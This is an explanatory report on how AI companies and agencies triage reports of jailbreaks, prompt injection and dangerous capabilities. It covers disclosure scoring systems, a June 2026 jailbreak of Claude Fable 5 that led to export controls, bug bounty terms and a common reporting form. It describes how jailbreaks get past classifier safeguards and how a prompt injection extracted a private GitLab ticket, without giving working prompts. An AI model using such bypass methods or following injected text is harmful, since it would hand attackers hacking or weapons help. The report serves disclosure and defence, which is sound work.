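# Triage of reports of AI vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities

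## What triage means for AI systems

Triage means sorting incoming reports by urgency and deciding who handles each one and how soon. The term comes from medicine, and software security teams adopted it for bug reports. AI companies now receive reports from staff, outside researchers, government testers and users. A report may describe a way to bypass a chatbot's refusals, a leak of private data, or a sign that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Someone has to check whether each report is true, judge how much harm could follow, and pass it to a person who can act on it. Most of the methods for doing this come from computer security, and much of the difficulty arises where they fit AI poorly.

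### What the reports are about

The broadest term is flaw, which means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or usage policy, whether or not harm has occurred. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting forms and proposes a common one, uses the word in roughly this sense. A flaw does not require an attacker. For example, an image generator has a flaw if the company promises that it shows professionals in the proportions found in the US population, but it draws nearly every surgeon as a man.

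A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an AI model reads and follows as an instruction. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a public list of vulnerabilities to this attack, includes one in GitLab, which companies use to store code and track bugs. It let an attacker extract the contents of a private bug ticket.

An incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. If a thief had used the GitLab flaw to copy a customer's private tickets, the theft would have been an incident. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, another public listing, gives the flaw's exploitation status as "none".

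A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or a filter on requests and answers. For example, a user might find a wording that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent when it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests instead of only one.

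A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. A model that can guide an untrained person through producing a pathogen has a dangerous capability even when all its safeguards work. A jailbreak is a failure of the safeguards meant to block access to such a capability.

All of these can arrive in the same inbox, often under the wrong name. For example, a report may say that a chatbot has given out weapons instructions. If the instructions are nonsense, the safeguard failed but the model has shown no dangerous ability. If they are correct but available in any library, the capability gain (what an attacker can do with the model but not with other available tools) is close to zero. If they are correct and hard to find elsewhere, the report should go to someone who can restrict the model that day. A team that files all three as "jailbreak"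 will handle at least two of them wrongly.

The label can also determine whether anyone looks at the report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of vendors offered no disclosure channel. Where policies addressed the matter, they counted prompt injection as in scope 71% of the time, harmful or unsafe outputs 45% and jailbreaks 27%. A person or organisation reporting a jailbreak therefore has a reason to call it something else. Longpre and colleagues try to remove that choice with a form that accepts every kind of flaw. It opens with yes-or-no questions, including whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and the answers determine which further questions appear.

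### How a software flaw moves from report to publication

Triage of AI reports is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw about it first and publishing after an agreed delay. The oldest CVD institution is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which has brokered software vulnerability reports since it was founded in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC is a coordinator, a body that receives reports and passes them to everyone who must act.

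The process begins when a finder writes to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor does not answer or several vendors are involved. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* advises recipients to assume that anyone who sends a report means well. In the GitLab case, a researcher with the username joaxcar sent the report through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for such findings.

Next, an analyst tries to reproduce the flaw. With ordinary software, this usually shows whether the report is valid, because the same input to the same version gives the same result. Even so, CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a case may need to validate the report independently.

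The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that vendors, customers and government agencies know they mean the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit corporation, maintains the programme, which began in 1999, and authorises other organisations, many of them software vendors, to assign identifiers within their own field. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists but does not show whether an organisation should deal with it first.

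Analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rank vulnerabilities by severity. They record factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, and its effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula converts these answers into a score from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 9.0 and above is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 is low. FIRST, a non-profit association for incident response teams, owns the specification.

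CVSS "is not a measure of risk", according to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database. The database's analysts score only a flaw's innate features, not whether anyone is exploiting it or what it would affect in a particular organisation. They also assume the worst where facts are missing, so a vulnerability published without any details scores 10.0, the maximum. CVSS is even less suited to jailbreaks than to software flaws.

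Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, created it in 2019 with CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An analyst answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists four possible actions and five questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much an attacker gains technically, whether the attack can run automatically, how far essential work depends on the product, and how badly public well-being could suffer.

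| Outcome | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Track | Takes no action now; fixes the flaw within the standard update timeline |
| Track* | Watches more closely for changes; same timeline |
| Attend | Brings in supervisors; fixes the flaw sooner than standard |
| Act | Brings in supervisors and leadership; fixes the flaw as soon as possible |

For the GitLab flaw, CIRCL lists no exploitation, no automation and a technical impact of "total". The last two answers depend on who runs the software and for what, so two organisations can rightly reach different outcomes for the same flaw. Coordinators need another tree because they don't fix flaws themselves. In the example in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, the options range from declining a report, through tracking it, to coordinating a response. SSVC is less fine-grained than a numerical score such as 7.3, but it shows the person holding the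 report what to do next.

While the vendor works on a fix, the finder keeps the flaw private for an agreed period called an embargo. If several vendors ship the same faulty component, the coordinator notifies all of them, because the first published fix also shows attackers where to look in the other vendors' products. No central authority sets the length of an embargo. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list embargoes as a common element of disclosure policies but don't require any particular policy.

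Then the vendor releases the fix and the parties publish. GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, and the public entry credits the finder by username. Customers still have to install the update, which CERT/CC treats as a separate phase. Publication also helps attackers, so the process assumes that defenders who know about a flaw can protect themselves faster than attackers can exploit it.

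Software security teams cannot give every flaw equal attention either. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 CVE entries in 2025. That was 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST still fell behind because submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now puts entries that meet set criteria first and labels the rest "lowest priority".

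### What changes with AI

Some security triage practice applies directly to AI systems. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommends applying existing security policies to machine learning. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) made an early argument that the policies themselves must change, because a claim about a model's behaviour has to meet a statistical standard and many serious complaints, such as those about bias, are not security matters.

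Everyone expects a spam filter, for example, to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only require updating the training data. A report of an easy method for getting any email past the filter is far more useful. At the other extreme, some outputs are so unacceptable that a single case is enough to warrant action. A triage team has to decide case by case where a report falls on that range.

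Chance also makes reports harder to reproduce. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in a hundred, an analyst who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 37% chance of never seeing it work (0.99 to the power of 100), and needs about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. An attacker can keep trying until it works. The company may also have changed the model under the same product name, so that a true report can no longer be reproduced, and a later version may bring the flaw back. Cattell and colleagues want vendors to keep the evidence from every accepted report and rerun it periodically.

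Cattell and colleagues also propose a different test, which defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the vendor's model card, a published document that describes what the system is for and what its limits are. The vendor first checks whether the submitted samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the card. A finder whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel. The test is weak when the card promises little, because few behaviours can then violate it. Cattell and colleagues concede that this excludes many reports about base models released for others to build on, and they propose adding widespread uses to the card even when the vendor never planned for them. *FLARE-AI* uses a broader definition that also counts breaches of implicit policies, which avoids this problem but leaves more room for dispute.

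The CVE naming system fits some AI flaws better than others. Flaws like GitLab's get CVE identifiers easily, and a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. Jailbreaks fit less well. Under the CVE rules, the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific hole. Most safeguards on models are imperfect detection in this sense. A universal jailbreak might qualify under the exception, but the rules do not make this clear. Many models also run only on their makers' servers, so even an accepted flaw may leave no public record. OpenAI, for example, states that it will generally not reserve a CVE identifier for server-side issues.

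One flaw may also affect several companies' models. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, observed that all models of a similar type share design failures, and that current technology may be unable to fix them. A flaw in a shared software library also affects many products, but the library's maintainers can write one patch for everyone, while each AI company has to retrain or filter its own model. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

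Fixes for AI systems are also more likely to disrupt legitimate use. A patch to ordinary code can often close a hole without affecting anything else, but a filter strict enough to stop a jailbreak will usually block some harmless requests too, from people such as nurses, chemistry students and security engineers. On a service that handles 100 million harmless requests a day, wrongly blocking one in a thousand means 100,000 refusals a day. A triage team therefore weighs the harm described in the report against the harm the fix would do, and may be right to leave a minor jailbreak unfixed.

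A dangerous capability may have no fix. The knowledge that makes a model useful for vaccine research overlaps with the knowledge that makes it dangerous, and nobody can reliably remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the useful knowledge. In that case, developers can only control access, by strengthening safeguards, allowing fewer users, monitoring use more closely, or withdrawing the model.

Even withdrawal fails once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version. Old software also stays in use on machines that nobody updates, but the person who skips an update is usually the one at risk, and so has a reason to install it. With released weights, the person deciding whether to update may be the attacker. Coordinated disclosure assumes that publication helps defenders faster than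 it helps attackers, and that assumption is much weaker here.

A report can itself be dangerous. Convincing proof that a jailbreak unlocks weapons instructions contains those instructions, and every colleague who receives a copy could leak them. Some evidence is also illegal to hold. Longpre and colleagues single out child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Their form screens for it at the start and directs it to the proper authorities.

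### Six questions

Any triage process for AI has to answer these, whoever runs it:

1. Who may report? An outsider needs a channel, and some assurance that using it will not end in a lawsuit or a closed account.
2. Is it true? Someone must decide how many attempts, on which version of the model, amount to proof.
3. How bad is it? For a jailbreak this turns largely on capability gain, which the finder is often in no position to judge.
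4. Who must know? Other developers may have the same flaw, and an agency may hold classified knowledge that changes the picture.
5. Who may order action? An engineer can approve a patch, but taking a model away from its users requires someone with far more authority, and in June 2026, when one jailbreak report led to Claude Fable 5 going offline, the order came from a government.
6. When does the public learn of it? The software answer is "once there is a fix", which is no answer for a flaw that will never have one.

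## How one jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and patch software vulnerabilities.

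In Anthropic's own evaluations, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. On Fable 5, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) passed requests that looked like hacking to Opus 4.8, so people who asked hacking questions got only the older model's abilities. A jailbreak that got past the classifiers could, at worst, give any member of the public the abilities of Mythos 5.

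On launch day, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote that its team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team's jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks with several steps. Davies called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had expected some jailbreaks. It planned to ensure that they were narrow or took a lot of work to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring.

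### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models were also a concern. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

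On Friday, 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and kept both models online. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who used export-control powers to restrict both models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

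Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

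### Where the accounts conflict

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, disagreed, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certain to be serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

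Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris described the report's contents as ordinary defensive work and denied that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, which is a reason for some caution, but did not pay for the opinion, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. Amazon has not publicly backed either side. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

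The evidence officials had is less clear. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" and that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics. But Anthropic had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the export-control bureau had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026), which reported the hearing, gives no detail of what CAISI had found before 12 June.

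Officials may have had more than Amazon's report. Officials told WIRED that the National Security Agency (NSA) had found ways to disable Fable 5's safeguards, according to a summary in AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*. The summary does not show whether the agency found them before the order. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for that suspicion (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

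Some officials also distrusted Anthropic before the launch. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before Amazon's warning.

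Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic refused to act. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "Dario refused." Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his post is not a first-hand account of the calls. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking similarly said Anthropic's opening position was that the issue was not real and it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told FOX Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within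 15 minutes.

Part of this dispute comes from treating a repair and a withdrawal as one request. Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. A repair required training a new classifier, which the company could hardly have done in an afternoon. The claim that Anthropic refused ever to make the repair depends on unnamed sources, and other unnamed sources contradict them.

Accounts also differ on how much notice Anthropic had. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes. An official said the administration had already been trying for hours, since early Friday, to get the company to pull the model. Even by Anthropic's timings, the letter came almost three hours after the 90 minutes ran out, and by the official's account the company had most of a working day. Either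 period is very short for a dispute about technical evidence. A source close to Anthropic said the government had known the launch date in advance and raised no objection.

### What the later tests found

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. It published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Task in Amazon's report | Other models that could do it |
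|---|---|
| Identify the same software vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Write the one exploit demonstration | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

For these tasks, then, an attacker gained almost no capability, because several other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could have produced the same output. Dozens of security professionals had made the same point in an open letter on 15 June, described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledged, however, that colleagues who signed the letter had not yet read the report.

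The retests leave open how much further a stronger model would get on harder material. Moussouris explained that Amazon's researchers had used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. If weaker models can find those too, the exercise cannot measure a stronger model's advantage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better test in *The Once and Future Fable 3* (2026). It would use real, unpatched software with a vulnerability that Mythos can exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. People would attack the software through Fable 5 with the reported technique, without being told where to look, and their results would be compared with those of people using the weaker models. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account includes no experiment of this kind.

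Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information with too little detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own results, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier therefore restores the intended limits on Fable 5 but does very little to limit what an attacker can do. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong".

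Anthropic has admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging, but it has given no figure for the increase. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites the company's count that the safeguards were triggering in under 5% of sessions at launch. Security workers were already complaining then that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive tasks. Moussouris had warned that any attempted fix would only make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic's admission partly supports that warning. The company has said it will keep refining the classifier.

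### The question left open at each step

At most steps someone acted while at least one of the six triage questions still had no answer.

| Step | Question still open |
|---|---|
| 9 June: Anthropic launches while the UK institute is reporting progress on a jailbreak | How bad is it? The industry had no agreed level of severity at which a jailbreak should delay a launch. |
| 11 June: Jassy tells Bessent | Who must know? The finding reached the Treasury Secretary because Jassy happened to be on a call, and not through a set channel for such reports. |
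| 12 June, 1 p.m.: officials demand withdrawal | How bad is it? Anthropic said other models could do the same, and officials were not persuaded. |
| 12 June, afternoon: Anthropic keeps the models online | Who may order action? The company treated the demand as open to argument until the letter arrived. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: Commerce imposes the controls | Is it true? Without details in the letter, Anthropic had to infer which report it was answering. |
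| 12–15 June: Anthropic, Sacks and Moussouris discuss the jailbreak in public | When does the public learn of it? No embargo held, and the new filter did not yet exist. |
| 26 June: Mythos 5 returns for approved organisations | How bad is it? Officials and Anthropic had still published no shared assessment. |
| 30 June: Commerce lifts the controls | Who may order action, and on what grounds? Lutnick may reimpose them "should circumstances change", with no stated threshold. |

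On the day the first organisations regained Mythos 5, the think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. Yet the quickest check was probably a comparison with other models. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could match the results. CAISI could have used the report to repeat that comparison, though a match would not have ruled out a more serious use of the same technique. Since then Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

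### The case for acting before the tests were done

Officials on 12 June did not have the retest results. They knew that Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release, that the safeguards kept its hacking abilities from the public, and that people outside the company had got past some of those safeguards within days. The harmlessness of the first output was little comfort, because it mattered less than what the next person could get from the model. The UK institute's progress also gave officials independent grounds to think that a broader jailbreak might be close.

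The warning was more credible because it came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* gives officials some benefit of the doubt for that reason. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it also competes with Anthropic for business customers. But Anthropic, the main party vouching that the jailbreak was harmless, had a large interest in keeping its new product on sale.

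Wrongly leaving Fable 5 online could also do more lasting harm than wrongly shutting it down, because officials can reverse a shutdown but not a successful attack on a bank or a hospital. Suppose a day of public access to Mythos-level hacking would do 100 times as much harm as a day without Fable 5. A shutdown would then be worthwhile if the chance of such access were above 1%, and few outsiders could have confidently put it lower that Friday. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the government's claim was nonsense, held that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and disputed the request afterwards, because a later request might be well founded.

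This argument justifies a short pause of Fable 5 while someone neutral checks the report. It is a much weaker justification for the rest of the order, which cut off Mythos 5. The selected organisations using Mythos 5 already had looser safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them little they didn't already have, and the order took a strong defensive tool from the people patching important software. The argument also weakens with each day that passes without evidence of a serious capability gain, so it could justify a weekend offline far more easily than the nearly three weeks that Fable 5's users waited.

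## How reports are received

Amazon's researchers could take the Fable 5 jailbreak to Anthropic, and their chief executive could raise it with the Treasury Secretary. Most finders have no such contacts. Suppose an independent researcher discovers a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The researcher wants all five companies to fix it, and would like to receive credit and avoid legal action. Only Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes meant for such a report. To earn a reward from either, the researcher must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

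### Which companies accept jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed information about biological threats. Researchers apply through HackerOne. Accepted researchers sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model running the company's current safeguards. Anthropic scores the answers they extract on an internal rubric and sets the payment at its discretion.

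People whom Anthropic turns away, or who refuse to sign, have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that they have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak of this kind. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Their claim is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal biology jailbreaks that people outside the bounty can use. But the page is undated, mentions no reward or confidentiality terms, and does not promise a reply.

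Anthropic accepts reports about hacking on much easier terms. After the June shutdown, it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The programme pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. If the researcher's technique works for both biology and hacking, it would fall under two Anthropic programmes with nearly opposite terms.

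In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The jailbreak has to defeat a challenge OpenAI sets in advance. The earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that got answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and only attempts in the Codex desktop app counted. A technique that worked on four of the questions, or only on the ChatGPT website, could have been nearly as dangerous and still missed the full reward.

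OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, prompt injections that hijack an AI agent at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. It will not consider jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine.

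Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies instead on feedback tools inside its products, which the researchers tried. A thumbs-down button let them label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe", but nobody acknowledged the report and they had no way to track it. A separate legal form covered content that is unlawful in the user's country. Neither tool had room to describe a jailbreak technique rather than a single bad answer.

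SpaceXAI's bounty programme refers problems with its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

One unanswered email cannot show how often the company ignores reports, or why. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention under-resourced safety teams and disorganisation as possible reasons, but also suspect a legal motive. A written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence, so a company may prefer not to create one. Anthropic and OpenAI face the same incentive but accept such reports anyway.

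| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Terms | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal, about biological threats | Application and NDA | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, public biology form | Universal, about biological threats | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Those that unlock hacking help | No NDA; finder agrees publication date with Anthropic | None |
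| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal, if they defeat OpenAI's challenge | Application and NDA | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None, with case-by-case exceptions | Open to the public | Not stated |
| Google, in-product feedback | Single answers only | No tracking | None |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Any model issue | None stated | None |

OpenAI pays more for some ordinary security flaws than for a universal biology jailbreak. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the company increased its rewards for such flaws in November. The new maximum, for an exceptional critical finding, is more than three times the jailbreak reward. But other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn at most $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the jailbreak reward. The jailbreak programmes differ from ordinary bug bounties more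 in their terms than in their rewards.

### One form for many recipients

The researcher therefore has to deal with several sets of rules. Longpre and colleagues measured how much such rules differ by comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and CERT/CC, but not xAI. The security researchers among these experts tested prototypes of the FLARE-AI form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

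The study identified five problems:

1. Finders don't know where to go. Many AI researchers had never heard of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. The rules on confidentiality were also hard to discover. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
2. Each system accepts different things and classifies them differently. Google, for example, sorted prompt attacks into four categories and took reports on only three of them.
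3. The forms ran from seven fields, in OpenAI's security form, to 53, in the one that MITRE runs for attacks on AI systems. A long form discourages finders, but a short one leaves out facts that the recipient needs.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so finders must fill in one form after another.
5. Few systems tell finders what to do with material that is illegal to possess.

The missing facts are often simple. To fix a flaw in Claude, for instance, an engineer needs to know the model, its version, and whether the finder reached it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Recipients also said they needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, since that affects how urgent it is, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked for this.

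Some of these counts have probably changed. Anthropic has since closed its vulnerability disclosure programme on HackerOne to new submissions and moved security reports to its bug bounty there.

FLARE-AI is meant to replace this series of forms with a single one. It opens with three yes-or-no questions, about past harm, malicious use and child sexual abuse material. The researcher with the biology jailbreak would answer yes only to the one about malicious use. The form would then add questions about what an attacker would need and want, which someone reporting an accidental failure would not see.

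The form requires only six fields: an identifier for the finder, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so a finder can stay anonymous, but the company then can't ask follow-up questions. Finders can fill in up to 30 fields, including how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. They report severity separately for one person and for society, because a flaw such as subtle misinformation may seem minor in a single chat but serious across millions of them.

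FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other software can read. Each piece of information carries a standard label, so a company's system can identify the affected model and send the report to the right team without anyone retyping it. The file can also be converted to CERT/CC's format. The finder can download the file without sending it, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

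There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI produces more reports or faster triage. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. In trial sessions, they found and fixed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, but they did not compare the new form with existing ones. Several recipients have committed to accepting FLARE-AI reports. The form saves finders time when they report to other companies, but it gives those companies no new reason to respond. A report sent to SpaceXAI through it could still receive only an automated reply.

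FLARE-AI also works poorly with the bounties, because its main advantage is that it sends a report to everyone affected at once, which a researcher who has signed an NDA may not be free to do.

### The dispute over secrecy

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Attackers can use a working universal jailbreak until every affected company has blocked it, and a researcher who posts one on social media makes it available to any attacker. Bounty participants also learn information that could help someone find another jailbreak, such as the test questions and details of the classifiers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful outputs.

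They object to how much else the agreements cover, and for how long. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the restrictions have no time limit and can stop a finder from warning a government. They also find it unclear whether a finder may report the same jailbreak to a second company.

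The researcher with the five-company jailbreak has signed both agreements, and so might breach Anthropic's by telling OpenAI, OpenAI's by telling Anthropic, and both by telling Google. The researcher can ask for consent, but Anthropic's published terms set no deadline for an answer. Those terms also let Anthropic share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely, so it could warn the other companies itself. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. But the researcher cannot make Anthropic warn the other companies, and may never learn whether it did.

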